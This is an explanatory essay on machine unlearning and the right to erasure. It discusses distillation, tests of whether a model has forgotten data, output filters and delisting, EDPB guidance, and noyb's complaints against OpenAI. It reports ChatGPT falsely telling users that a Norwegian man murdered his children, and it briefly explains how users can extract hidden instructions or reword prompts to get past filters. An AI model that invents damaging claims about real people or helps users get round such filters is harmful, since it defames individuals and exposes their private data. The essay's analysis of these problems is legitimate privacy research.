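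Influence can also pass from one model to another through outputs. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, measured how much of the teacher's memorised text the student also memorises. They trained a teacher on a million web texts, then trained a student on the same texts with the teacher's guidance. A model counted as having memorised a text if, given 50 tokens of it, it continued with exactly the next 50. The student memorised only 18 of the 1,955 texts that the teacher had memorised but a student-sized model trained without the teacher had not. By the paper's overall estimate, students gained 78% of the teacher's advantage in general ability and 2% of its memorisation. A student trained on text that the teacher wrote,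 instead of on its probabilities for each token, memorised 2.7 times as many of the texts that only the teacher had memorised.

So patterns pass to student models much more readily than records do, but students can still leak information about records. In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the student had memorised as many tokens as the teacher for about 11% of the private samples. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) found that a student can reveal which records its teacher used while supervising it.

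A student can even learn records that were not in its training data. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a teacher on points that had each been randomly given one of three labels, so the teacher could only memorise them. They then trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for 60% of the points. The student labelled about half of the other 40% correctly, while a model trained on the labels alone got about 30% right, no better than guessing. In some other settings the student got all the unseen labels right. The networks were mostly small, and the student needed the teacher's full probabilities, which chatbots seldom provide. Still, a company that distils a model cannot assume that Helen's data are absent from the student just because they were absent from its training set.

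Removing her influence from a student may therefore mean retraining it. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* (2025) reduces the amount of retraining by extending sharded training to teachers and students. Each part of the student learns from only a few teachers, so when one teacher changes, the developer has to retrain only some of one part. As with ordinary sharding, the developer has to plan for this from the start.

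Model copies that people have already downloaded are technically simpler to deal with but a worse problem in practice. CNIL recommends that the developer supply an updated model, contractually require users to use a regularly updated version where necessary, and encourage holders of earlier versions to delete them. A developer that does not know who holds those versions can only encourage deletion.

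### Where a duty of removal could stop

The duty could apply only to the model that the developer trained on Helen's post. This developer received her request and is the most likely to have the training data, so it knows what to remove and can retrain. Everyone else would at most receive a notice. But under this rule, a developer could correct its main model and keep selling a smaller one, distilled from the old version, that still reveals her illness.

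Extending the duty to every model the developer controls closes that gap, because it makes the developer responsible wherever it is able to act. The extra work is moderate if the developer rebuilds its smaller models from the corrected one at the next release. Helen would still have no remedy for models that other people run.

A broader rule would cover every model that still contains the information, whoever operates it. It makes no difference to Helen which chatbot tells her employer, and under the GDPR each controller is responsible for the personal data it holds. But she can't find all these models, and someone who fine-tuned a downloaded model usually can't retrain it because they lack the original training data. They could repeat the fine-tuning on a corrected version, which costs much less than retraining, if that version exists and someone tells them about it. Tools like Genmod make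 the rule more realistic for published models, though not for models that companies keep private.

The widest duty would cover every model the data have influenced at all. This would suit someone who thinks people should control every use of their data, but for a single post it has no sensible limit. Chatbots' answers end up on web pages and developers train new models on those pages, so Helen's post would soon have some minute effect on a large share of the industry's models.

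The case is much stronger for a large unlawful collection, because distillation passes on general ability so well. If Everalbum had trained a student model on the outputs of its face recogniser before deleting the recogniser, the company could have given up the photographs and the original model but kept most of what it had gained from them.

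## Whether a model can be said to have forgotten

Suppose the developer has chosen which texts about Helen to remove and has run an unlearning method on its language model. When users ask about her health, the model no longer mentions multiple sclerosis. People might say the model has forgotten, but they also say this of a name that comes back to them an hour later, and forgetting of that kind would be little use to Helen. Psychologists have long had ways of telling whether a memory is gone or is still stored but not recalled, and researchers can apply some of them to models.

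### Gone or out of reach

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, tested 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. The students heard a list of words, with a category before each word or group of words, such as "crimes" before "treason" and "theft". Half then wrote down every word they could remember without help, while the other half had a sheet listing the categories. On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, the students with the sheet recalled about 20 more words, or 126% more. The others had heard the same list, so they had probably stored many of the missing words too. Tulving and Pearlstone describe such words as available in memory but not accessible. Students who took the first test without the categories generally recalled more words when they were given them in a second test.

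A student who sees "crimes" might guess "theft" without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone checked for this using data on which words people think of first when they hear a category. On one of the lists, students who saw the categories wrote down an average of 3.1 more words than those who didn't. If those extra words had been guesses, 0.16 of them would have been correct on average, but the actual gain was 1.7 correct words. The same doubt arises with models, because a right answer can come from somewhere other than the data the developer tried to remove.

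Michaelian (2010) argues in *The Epistemology of Forgetting* that most human forgetting is a loss of access to stored memories. People recognise supposedly forgotten items far more often than chance would predict, and can often recall them when something recreates the original situation. Michaelian argues that this kind of forgetting is mostly good for people because it clears away clutter. A woman known in the research literature as AJ lacked it. She could describe in detail what had happened to her on a given date decades earlier, but almost anything she saw or heard set off a chain of further memories.

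Michaelian is concerned with what is good for the person who forgets, but erasure is meant to benefit the person who is forgotten, so it needs a stricter standard. A diagnosis that remains stored but is hard to retrieve can still harm Helen if someone finds the right cue.

Relearning can reveal a memory even when no cue brings it back. In *Memory* (1885), Ebbinghaus describes learning lists of nonsense syllables and relearning them later. He used the time he saved in relearning a list to measure how much he had retained. If a list took 20 minutes to learn and 14 minutes to relearn, the savings would be (20 − 14) ÷ 20 = 30%. According to SuperMemo, a maker of learning software, Ebbinghaus's savings were 58% after 20 minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after 31 days. He therefore still retained something of the lists after a month, whether or not he could recite them.

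In everyday use, "forgetting" covers all of these cases. Frise (2018), in *Forgetting*, proposes that someone forgets a thing if they have learned it, fail to bring it to mind, and either mean to do so or cannot. A quiz contestant who goes blank on the fifth US president has forgotten the answer in this sense, but may still know it was James Monroe. Frise also requires the failure to be internal. If a friend shows you a film of what you were doing a year ago, you find out what you did but have still forgotten it. A chatbot's web search is external in the same way.

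### Four criteria for a model

These distinctions suggest four criteria for saying that a model has forgotten something, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. The model no longer states the information when users ask for it.
2. Ordinary prompting cannot bring it out, even if the prompts supply cues or approach the subject indirectly.
3. Nobody can read it from the model's internal representations, which are the numbers the model computes on the way from input to output.
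4. The model relearns it no faster than a model that never had it.

Direct questions correspond to the test without category names in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment, and prompting corresponds to the test with them. Researchers can also examine a model's internal representations, usually by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the information from the model's internal numbers alone. The experiment had no equivalent, because psychologists in 1966 could not look inside a student's memory. The relearning test uses Ebbinghaus's method.

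Relearning speed is informative only when compared with something, because a developer can teach almost any model a short text by training on it for long enough. Ebbinghaus compared his second attempt with his first. That comparison would be misleading for a model, because it was learning everything else at the same time when it first trained on the dentist's page. It can now write fluent sentences and has seen many telephone numbers, so it would learn even an unfamiliar number quickly.

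Comparison with a retrained model solves this problem, because that model has the same general abilities but has never trained on the page. Suppose the unlearned model relearns the dentist's number in 10 training steps. If the retrained model also takes 10, the speed comes from general ability. If it takes 40, the savings are 1 − 10 ÷ 40 = 75%, and some trace of the number has probably survived. Relearning much more slowly than the retrained model would be suspicious too, because a model that had never seen the number would have no special difficulty with it.

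The other three criteria also work best as comparisons with the retrained model. If prompting or probing that model also reveals a link between Helen's symptoms and MS, finding the link in the unlearned model does not show that her post left a trace.

### Dorian and three modes of forgetting

Aslam and colleagues give the example of Dorian, an invented victim of false fraud allegations that never spread beyond a few anonymous posts. His case is a convenient test because a model trained without those posts would contain nothing about the alleged fraud. In the example, the developer uses an approximate unlearning method to remove the allegations while keeping other information about him, such as that he is an innovative entrepreneur and a skilled gardener.

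When Aslam and colleagues discuss whether the model still "knows" of the allegations, they use the word in a functional sense. A system knows something if it has encoded it in a way that lets the system reproduce it or act on it "under appropriate conditions". The system need not have beliefs or a mind. Strictly speaking, they reserve "knowledge" for what is true, so a model can hold information about a fraud that never happened but not knowledge of it, though this distinction makes no difference to Dorian.

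They describe three modes of forgetting, or of not knowing:

- The model never knew of the allegations, or has forgotten them exactly. The developer left the posts out from the start or retrained without them.
- The model knew of the allegations and has forgotten them imperfectly. Approximate unlearning usually has this result.
- The model knows of the allegations but does not act on them. A filter might block any answer that connects Dorian with fraud.

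A model that never trained on the posts meets all four criteria. A model behind a good filter may meet only the first, or the first two if no prompt gets past the filter. Aslam and colleagues give the example of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that sometimes produced near-copies of public code. Its operator added a filter to block exact matches, but the model kept the patterns it had learned from that code. They call this suppression rather than true forgetting, which leaves open whether suppression can satisfy a duty to erase.

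Imperfect forgetting ranges from a model that repeats the allegations as soon as someone rephrases the question to one that only a relearning test can distinguish from a retrained model. Dorian would presumably expect something close to the second. Aslam and colleagues doubt that current methods provide it, and quote a paper on removing artists' styles from image generators that concedes that "highly adversarial prompts may still trigger partial leakage".

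Treating exact forgetting and never knowing as one mode of forgetting is slightly odd, because on Frise's account nobody can forget what they never learned. A retrained model never learned of the allegations, so it has not forgotten them. The developer has replaced the model that had learned of them. In sharded training, where a developer might replace one of 20 component models and keep the other 19, it is harder to say whether the model has forgotten or been replaced. But Dorian wants the allegations gone, and it hardly matters to him whether the model he asked about still exists.

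The difficult part of the functional definition is "appropriate conditions". If these include only ordinary questions, a model that remembers the allegations but reliably refuses to discuss them counts as not knowing them. If they include any amount of further training, every model counts as knowing the allegations, because training could teach them from scratch. One way to draw the line is to call a condition appropriate if the retrained model, which never had the information, would fail under it. Pasting the allegations into the prompt doesn't meet this test, because either model could then repeat them. But if the unlearned model completes a vague hint about Dorian with the details of the supposed fraud and the retrained model does not, the unlearned model still knows of the allegations.

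### What image models retain

Researchers have run comparisons like these mostly on image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain. They have found that a model can do very badly on the data it was supposed to forget and still retain a good deal of information from it.

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, tested whether unlearned models keep traces of forgotten pictures. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, and then used various unlearning methods to remove half of the training pictures in one category. They made copies of each forgotten picture, with changes too small for people to notice, and showed the same copies to the unlearned model and a retrained one. They divided the share of copies the unlearned model labelled correctly by the share the retrained model labelled correctly, and described a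 ratio above 1 as residual knowledge. For example, if the unlearned model labels 60 of 100 copies correctly and the retrained model only 40, the ratio is 1.5.

With changes of about 0.03 on the paper's scale, more than 7% of the forgotten pictures showed residual knowledge. For some pictures, both models gave the same answer on the original and differed only on the altered copies, so testing the original alone would have shown no difference. The altered copies work rather like the category names in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment. They are also realistic, since someone who asks a company to forget a photograph has often taken several similar ones.

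The paper also proves that some disagreement near forgotten data is "inevitable", even if a method comes with a certified removal guarantee. The proof is weaker than that word suggests. It assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, and the probability of disagreement it establishes is at most

2δ ÷ (1 − e^−ε)

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 1 in 100,000, this is about 0.02%. The 7% from the experiments is better evidence that the problem matters in practice.

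Hsu and colleagues also measured relearning. They trained each model on the forgotten pictures again until its loss on them was within 5% of the original model's, and counted the passes this took. The table gives averages over three runs for some of the methods. The last column shows the result of Ebbinghaus's formula, with the retrained model's time in place of the time for first learning.

| Model | Forgotten pictures it labels wrongly | Passes to relearn | Savings |
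|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 9% | 17.3 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 61% | 1 | 94% |
| NegGrad+ (gradient ascent, plus training on the remaining data) | 14% | 1 | 94% |
| EU-k (retraining only the last layers) | 1% | 4.3 | 75% |
| SSD (weakening the parameters most important to the forget set) | 66% | 7.3 | 58% |
| SCRUB (training a copy to imitate the old model selectively) | 12% | more than 30 | below −73% |
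| RURK (the paper's own method) | 15% | more than 30 | below −73% |

Gradient ascent shows most clearly why wrong answers are poor evidence of forgetting. It made the model mislabel 61% of the pictures it was meant to forget. The retrained model mislabelled far fewer, because it had trained on the other half of the category and still recognised most of them. But a single pass of training restored the old performance, so gradient ascent had evidently changed the answers without removing what the model had learned from those pictures.

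Models treated with SCRUB and RURK took longer to relearn the forgotten pictures than the retrained model did, so they showed no savings. But they did not match the retrained model's behaviour either, and someone who noticed the unusually slow relearning might infer that the developer had tried to remove something. The figures are also rough, because the retrained model's relearning time varied by several passes between runs. RURK did less well on a much smaller dataset, with 200 pictures in each of five categories. There it took 2 passes to the retrained model's 3.3, which is a savings of 40%.

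*Erase at the Core* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) examined a classifier's internal representations. It tested ten methods for removing 100 categories from a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The original model correctly labelled 79% of the training pictures in those 100 categories, and a model retrained without them labelled none correctly. An unlearning method can match that 0% without much forgetting, by making the model avoid the 100 labels.

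Lee and colleagues measured how much information about the forgotten labels remained in the last few internal layers. On their scale, 0 matches the retrained model and 1 matches the original. The nine existing methods scored between 0.40 and 0.87. COLA, which scored highest, got every forgotten picture wrong, as the retrained model did, but by this measure it had removed only about 13% of the extra information. Lee and colleagues also cite work in which researchers recovered much of an unlearned model's accuracy on the forgotten categories by training a new final layer and leaving the inner layers unchanged.

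The paper's own method, which applies unlearning to several layers at once, scored 0.05. On CIFAR-100, a smaller collection, it scored 0.29, which was still the best result, but a clear trace remained.

A second measure in the same paper compares a model's internal representations of the forgotten categories with the original model's. A score of 100 means they are the same. Lee and colleagues count lower scores as better, but the retrained model scored 86, because much of what a classifier learns from pictures of cars also helps it to represent pictures of lorries. Lee and colleagues' method scored 39, so it changed the representations far more than retraining without the forgotten pictures did. If the aim is a model like one that never trained on the data, 39 is too low. COLA scored 89, which is closer to the retrained model, even though it retained the most information about the labels.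 A developer could make either method look better by choosing which measure to report.

### Measuring how fast a model relearns

Counting passes ignores how performance improves along the way. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose a score that takes the whole process into account. After each training step on the forgotten data, they take the model's error and subtract the lowest error that training can reach. The score is the sum of these differences:

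delay = Σ (error after step *t* − lowest error)

Suppose two unlearned models both start with an excess error of 8. Over the next three steps of relearning, the first model's error falls to 4, 2 and 1, and the second's falls to 1, 0 and 0. Adding up each model's errors gives delays of 15 and 9. The models performed equally badly before relearning, so only the relearning shows that the second retained more.

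Tran and Woo want unlearning to make the delay as long as possible. This aim is questionable because a model can have a long delay just by performing very badly at the start. A third model that falls from 16 to 2, 0 and 0 has a delay of 18, the highest of the three, although it relearns almost everything in one step. In their tests on small photographs, a method called SalUn had a long delay but also did serious damage. After SalUn removed a random 30% of the training data, the model correctly labelled only 57% of the remaining training pictures, compared with 93% for a retrained model.

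They also tested versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion after various methods had removed its ability to produce nude images. Adding their two techniques to SalUn cut its nudity score from 0.50 to 0.25 but shortened the delay from 530 to 507, so the version that produced less nudity was slightly easier to retrain to produce it. This fits the pattern from the classifiers, but the experiment had no retrained generator for comparison, so nobody can say whether 507 and 530 are both close to the score of a generator never trained on such images or both far below it.

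### Applying the criteria to language models

The most direct evidence on language models comes from prompting them. In tests on family relationships by Wu and colleagues, a user could often deduce a removed relationship from facts the model still gave. A model retrained without that relationship would allow the same deduction, so this does not show that the removed statement left a trace.

Aslam and colleagues are sceptical of language-model benchmarks such as TOFU, which tests whether a model has lost particular facts about invented people. They object that such tests often use artificial data and check only for known weaknesses. A model could pass by giving wrong answers to the benchmark's questions, much as the classifiers gave wrong labels.

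The image results do not translate directly into figures for language models. A category of photographs shares shapes and colours with many other categories, so even a retrained classifier has most of what it needs to learn that category. Telephone numbers share almost nothing useful with each other, so a trace of one is easier to recognise, provided the test does not itself teach the model the number.

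One way to avoid that would be to relearn only part of the forget set. For example, after removing the web pages of 100 dentists from a model, a developer could train a test copy on 50 of those pages again. The copy will learn the numbers on those 50 pages. If it also starts to complete the other 50 numbers correctly, they must have survived in its parameters, since nothing on the first 50 pages could reveal them. The retrained model is hardly necessary as a control here, because it would almost never guess a number correctly.

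The same design would be less conclusive for Dorian, because a model trained on several allegations of fraud might accuse anyone named in a similar prompt, including people it had no information about. A retrained model would show how often that happens.

### Whether "forgetting" is the wrong word

Some writers doubt that machines can forget at all. *Memory Undone* (Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) cites the philosopher Bernard Stiegler for the view that technology exists mainly to retain things and is therefore structurally unsuited to forgetting. Michaelian's work suggests a related objection. Human memory and computer memory solve different problems, and Michaelian considers computer memory an extremely poor model for human memory. If so, there is little reason to expect the comparison to work better in the other direction.

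Another objection is practical. Most people would take "the model has forgotten you" to mean that the information is gone, but a company could say it truthfully, in a psychologist's sense, of a model that would produce the information again after one good cue. Makovska and colleagues themselves use "forgetting" as an umbrella term for very different things, including deleting a file (erasure), removing its influence from a model (unlearning) and never collecting data about certain people (exclusion). They add that forgetting also varies in whether it is intentional, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. Dorian would therefore learn very little from the word about what the developer has done.

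The objection from computer memory is the weakest of these. Michaelian has in mind a device that stores each item at an address and returns it unchanged until someone deletes it. A neural network runs on such a device but does not store what it has learned that way. Individual training examples have no separate locations in its parameters, some prompts bring out information that others do not, and relearning can be much faster than learning. The same features make it hard to tell whether a person has forgotten something, which is why the psychologists' tests are useful. None of these tests requires the model to have experiences or beliefs, just as Ebbinghaus's measure of savings did not depend on what relearning a list felt like.

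Stiegler's point is more persuasive as a description of how companies build systems than as a claim about the limits of what they can build. If a developer retrains a model without Dorian's posts, the new model will not contain the allegations, whatever the technology's general tendency. Old copies of the model may survive elsewhere if the developer fails to replace them all, but they are not evidence that the new model retains the allegations.

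The most serious worry is misleading the public, and avoiding the word "forgotten" would not remove it, because "unlearned", "removed" and "deleted" are just as easy to misunderstand. Aslam and colleagues recommend that developers state which mode of forgetting they aim for and justify any choice weaker than exact forgetting. The developer could also tell Dorian which of the four criteria it tested, and whether it compared the results with a retrained model. After most approximate unlearning, the developer has evidence for saying "the model no longer mentions the allegations when asked about you", but not for the much stronger claim that "the model has forgotten them".

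## Whether withholding information counts as erasing it

A developer who can say only that its model no longer mentions the allegations against Dorian may wonder why it used unlearning, when it could have left the parameters alone and stopped the chatbot from repeating the allegations. This is output suppression, the mode of forgetting in which, as Aslam and colleagues put it, the model knows of the allegations but does not act on them. It takes little effort and works almost immediately. Whether it can satisfy a request for erasure depends largely on whether the right covers what a company holds or only what it gives out.

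### How output suppression works

Suppose Helen asks the operator of a chatbot to stop it from telling people that she has multiple sclerosis. The operator can intervene at several points:

- A prompt filter checks the user's question before the model receives it. If the question contains Helen's full name, the user gets a standard refusal and the model never runs.
- An answer filter checks the model's reply before the user sees it. A simple one looks for Helen's name near the words "multiple sclerosis". A more elaborate one is a second model that judges whether the reply reveals someone's health.
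- An instruction, which the operator adds to every conversation out of the user's sight, tells the model not to discuss Helen's health.
- A trained refusal results from training the model further on examples in which it declines such questions.

Filters and instructions do not change a model's parameters. Training a model to refuse a question does change them, but they can still encode the answer. Suppression is meant to meet the first of the four criteria for forgetting, that the model no longer states the information when users ask. A good filter may also meet the second by withstanding indirect prompts. None of these measures is designed to remove the information from the model's internal representations or to slow relearning.

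To withhold information, the operator usually has to keep a record of it. The simple answer filter needs both Helen's name and her illness. The instruction also contains both, so a user who gets the chatbot to repeat its instructions will learn her diagnosis. Broader filters don't need such a record, but they block too much. A filter that blocks anything resembling a telephone number would protect the dentist without storing the number, but it would also withhold the number of the nearest emergency clinic.

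### Delisting as a precedent

The argument for accepting suppression is that parameters on a server do Helen no harm by themselves. She is harmed if her employer reads about her illness or if a hiring tool marks her down for it. Both happen through a model's outputs, so an operator that blocks those outputs has removed the harm.

Suppression can protect her where retraining does not. If the chatbot finds her friend's blog through a web search, a retrained model will repeat the diagnosis, but an answer filter can block it. Adding a filter is also much faster than retraining, which matters under a law that requires erasure "without undue delay".

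EU law has accepted something similar since *Google Spain SL. v Agencia Espanola de Proteccion de Datos* (2014), in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled on newspaper notices about Mario Costeja González's old debts. Google had to delist the notices, or remove the links to them, only from searches for his name. Other searches, such as one for the address of the house, could still find them. *The Court of Justice of the EU Judgment on Data Protection* (Kuner, 2015) describes the result as a right to "suppress links".

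Costeja González and several governments had argued that an authority could order Google to withdraw the information from its indexes and temporary memory. The CJEU required only a change to the list of results, but it based that duty partly on the right to erasure. It also held that people need not show that the link harms them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that erasure is only about preventing harm.

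Delisting counts as erasure under the GDPR. The precedent alone did not settle this. The directive then in force entitled people to "rectification, erasure or blocking", so the court could order Google to hide a link without deciding whether hiding is erasing. Article 17 of the GDPR mentions only erasure, and in *GC v Google* (2019) the CJEU again traced delisting to the right to erasure and cited Article 17 as a basis for it.

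A more serious difficulty is that the Spanish case involved two organisations. The newspaper had published the notices, and the court observed that a publisher may be able to rely on an exemption for journalism that a search engine lacks. Google connected the page with a name, and stopped doing so when it removed the link. A developer whose model has memorised Helen's diagnosis holds the content itself. There may be good reasons to keep her post on the forum, but they don't justify keeping a copy in the model's parameters. The judgment best supports suppression where a company has an independent justification for keeping the information.

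### Hiding a category from a classifier

In *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE*, Chakrabarti and Baranwal (2026) treat data removal as a matter of behaviour. They contrast structural unlearning, which changes a model's parameters, with functional forgetting, in which the parameters stay the same but the model "behaves as if the forgotten data never existed". Their method, ERASE, is for classifiers, which have no written prompts or answers to filter, so it alters the input instead.

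Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into broad groups such as insects and cats, and the developer wants it to stop recognising cockroaches but to go on recognising other insects. From the training pictures of each kind of insect, ERASE calculates which small changes to a picture most increase the model's error. It combines the results into a single disturbance:

disturbance = *s* × (direction for cockroaches) − *t* × (average direction for other insects)

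The first term pushes pictures of cockroaches away from the right answer, and the second protects the model's accuracy on other insects. A short optimisation sets the strengths *s* and *t*. The model first classifies each submitted picture as usual. If the result is "insect", the system adds the disturbance and classifies the picture again, which causes most cockroaches to be misclassified.

The paper tests this on photographs, brain recordings and data from wearable sensors. The table shows average accuracy before and after for three of the datasets. "Close relatives" are the other members of the same group, such as the other insects.

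| What the model should forget | Accuracy on it | Accuracy on close relatives |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of object in small photographs | 83% → 15% | 83% → 69% |
| One type of brain recording | 97% → 71% | 99% → 95% |
| One person's movements, recorded by wearable sensors | 97% → 76% | 96% → 93% |

On the photographs, ERASE barely affected the model's accuracy on pictures outside the forgotten kind, and it still labelled 83% of them correctly. DELETE, a competing method that changes the model's parameters, reduced accuracy on the forgotten kind to almost zero but also reduced accuracy on the other pictures to 34%.

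The wearable-sensor test is the closest of these to a real erasure request. The model identifies whether someone is walking, sitting and so on. A model never trained on a particular woman's recordings would probably still recognise her walking, because such models are meant to work on new people, though the paper reports no retrained model for comparison. ERASE makes the model worse at recognising her movements, so she gets a worse service after asking for erasure, and the result does not resemble a model that never had her data.

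On one set of photographs, the membership inference attack scored 0.98 against the original model and 0.37 with ERASE. The paper counts lower scores as better, but a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An attacker who noticed the pattern and reversed every answer would score 0.63, which is still far below 0.98.

Chakrabarti and Baranwal acknowledge other limits. The influence of the forgotten data may remain in the parameters, where someone with access to them could expose it. They tested only attacks that use the model's outputs and did not study repeated or simultaneous requests. ERASE also depends on stored directions calculated from the training data. The paper likens these directions to "fingerprints". To forget one person, the company would have to keep a summary of that person's recordings. The paper's description of the method as "regulation-compliant data removal" goes well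 beyond this evidence.

### A promise not to use what one holds

In an analogy from Aslam and colleagues, a state records its citizens' movements and promises never to use or share the records. An operator that relies on a filter is in a similar position, because it keeps the information and promises not to release it. In the analogy the promise is fully credible, but an operator may fail to keep its promise even if it is sincere.

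Suppose an answer filter stops 99.9% of attempts to learn Helen's diagnosis, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. A neighbour who asks once will almost certainly learn nothing. Someone who runs 1,000 differently worded prompts has a much better chance of getting at least one answer:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent. A filter that checks only English may fail every time someone asks in Finnish, while a limit on the number of questions would make a long search harder. But an attacker still needs only one kind of wording that the operator failed to anticipate.

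If the developer publishes the weights, its promise doesn't bind the people who download them. Filters and hidden instructions are separate from the parameter file, so other people can run the model without them. A trained refusal comes with the file, but further training can undo it, much as it undid the effects of gradient ascent in Hsu and colleagues' image classifiers. Someone who steals the weights gets the same access, as does a company that buys the developer and sees no reason to maintain the filter.

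Even if a model never revealed the information it withholds, people could still have reason to object. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) warns that indiscriminate collection of training data from the web may make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves. Someone with a new diagnosis might decide not to ask for advice on a patients' forum. Collecting data for a model can therefore harm people whatever the model outputs. This is a stronger reason not to scrape the forum than to change the model's parameters later, though some people might post more freely if they knew they could have a post properly removed.

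The analogy also overlooks that a state can look up a citizen's movements in its file, while a developer cannot look Helen up in a model's parameters and would have to question or probe the model as an attacker would. If that yields her diagnosis, the developer holds it in much the same sense as the state holds its file. If nobody can extract it by any means, what remains is closer to the effect of the child's record on the height formula, and the analogy is much weaker.

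The GDPR's wording also suggests that suppression is not erasure, because it makes restriction of processing a separate right. Austria's data protection authority does not accept blocked access as erasure either. If the model contains Helen's diagnosis, a filter therefore gives her something like restriction rather than erasure, unless the reasoning about delisting extends to models.

### The EDPB's interim answer

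The EDPB's draft guidelines, adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026, accept filters for now but do not call them erasure. In paragraph 60, the EDPB acknowledges that after training, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model". It lists this difficulty among the consequences for the people concerned, and the more serious those consequences are, the harder it is for a developer to justify scraping on the basis of its legitimate interests.

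Paragraph 74 covers the GDPR's special categories of data, such as data about health, religion or political opinions. The law prohibits using them unless an exception applies, but a developer that scrapes the web will collect some by accident. The EDPB expects the developer to avoid collecting such data as far as it can and to delete any it finds in its datasets, including when someone makes a plausible request. During development, it should test the model's resistance to attacks and add output filters. If sensitive data still appear in an answer, the developer must act immediately, for instance by strengthening the filters or restricting certain prompts.

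The draft lists unlearning last, as a measure for the "longer term". Its wording, that unlearning "should also be considered is necessary", is garbled and could mean either that developers must always consider it or that they must do so only if necessary. The EDPB adds that unlearning may become an alternative to filters or retraining if its methods can one day guarantee the deletion of specific data. The draft's paragraph on unlearning would cover Helen's illness but not the dentist's telephone number.

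Britain tolerates old backups only until a new backup overwrites them, but the draft sets no comparable end point for filters. So a developer could keep filtering Helen's diagnosis for as long as it considers unlearning immature.

The legal basis for this leniency is *GC v Google*. Four people in France had asked Google to delist pages about them, including a satirical montage about a politician's alleged affair and a report of a man's conviction for sexual assaults on children. If the prohibition on processing sensitive data applied to search engines without qualification, Google could hardly index the web, because it cannot know in advance what every page contains. The CJEU refused to exempt search engines, but held that the prohibition binds them only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google therefore has to check a link when the person concerned asks, under the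 supervision of the authorities. If the page contains sensitive data, Google may keep the link only if this is strictly necessary for other people's freedom of information.

The reasoning was controversial even when applied to search engines. European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) argues that nobody has established which exception allows Google to process sensitive data. The EDPB extends the reasoning to scraping only if the developer's activity has relevant similarities to a search engine's, the sensitive data remain only by accident and are difficult or impossible to identify beforehand, and the developer takes measures to prevent the data from spreading.

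Lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs, writing on the firm's blog Privacy World in July 2026, object that the comparison with search engines fails on the most important point. In their view, the court could be flexible because a search engine can always undo the harm to an individual by delisting a result on request, and the removal can be verified. A developer cannot remove one person's data from a trained model in this way and can only filter the outputs. The lawyers also argue that filters do not reduce the interference with people's rights, because the data remain in the weights. They therefore see a test that gives credit for filters as a test of the developer's diligence, not of the effect on people.

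The court's stated reason for being flexible was that a search engine is responsible for showing the link, not for the page behind it. It did not give the reversibility of delisting as a reason. But the duty it imposed would make little sense if Google could not remove a link for one person, so the lawyers' inference is reasonable.

Their contrast is stronger on verification than on individual treatment. An operator can aim a filter at one person, as in Helen's case, but Helen cannot check that it works. Costeja González could type his name into Google and see whether the links were gone, whereas Helen would have to try every question that might bring out her diagnosis. The claim that filters do not reduce interference seems too strong, because Helen is better off if her employer cannot get the diagnosis from the chatbot, even if it remains in the weights.

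The EDPB's draft guidelines require developers to check regularly whether their measures work and to replace those that do not. This is helpful, but it leaves the checking mainly to the developers themselves. The guidelines could change before the EDPB adopts a final version.

### Two complaints about ChatGPT

The privacy organisation noyb has asked regulators to rule on false statements that ChatGPT made about two people. The organisation's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) describes the first complaint, which concerned a public figure whose date of birth the chatbot repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date. According to noyb, the company said it could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but only by blocking all information about him.

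An answer filter that looks for a date of birth next to the name would be narrower than blocking everything, so OpenAI's reply shows the limits of the tools it was using or willing to use at the time, not of suppression in general. Blocking everything would also have been a poor solution for a public figure, because people have legitimate questions about public figures.

The second complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT whether it had any information about him. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), it answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town.

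OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that it had since added web search, which makes answers more accurate. noyb agrees that the chatbot stopped calling Holmen a murderer after the change, but objects that the false information may still be in the system. It argues that the GDPR covers data a company uses internally as well as data it discloses, so a company may not simply "hide" false information from its users.

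That argument works better for the true details than for the murders. Jansen points out in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that such inventions are new content, not reproductions of incorrect training data. OpenAI may therefore have no record of the murders to remove. noyb suggests that only retraining the entire model could give Holmen certainty, but a model retrained without any text about him could still invent a crime when someone asks who he is. Controlling what the chatbot says is the more direct remedy for invented statements, while removing the source could make a difference for any true details that came from the training data.

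noyb's own demands leave room for suppression. It asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to fine-tune the model until it no longer gives inaccurate results. Fine-tuning of that kind could simply teach the model to decline questions about Holmen.

Neither complaint has led to a decision. noyb's log of the first case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, records that Austria's authority attempted conciliation in May 2024. In June, OpenAI replied to the man's request for access to his data, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. The authority concluded in September that the case was not Austria's alone. By January 2025, the case had reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because OpenAI has its main European establishment in Ireland. noyb's overview of its cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the complaint as pending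 two years and five months after it was filed.

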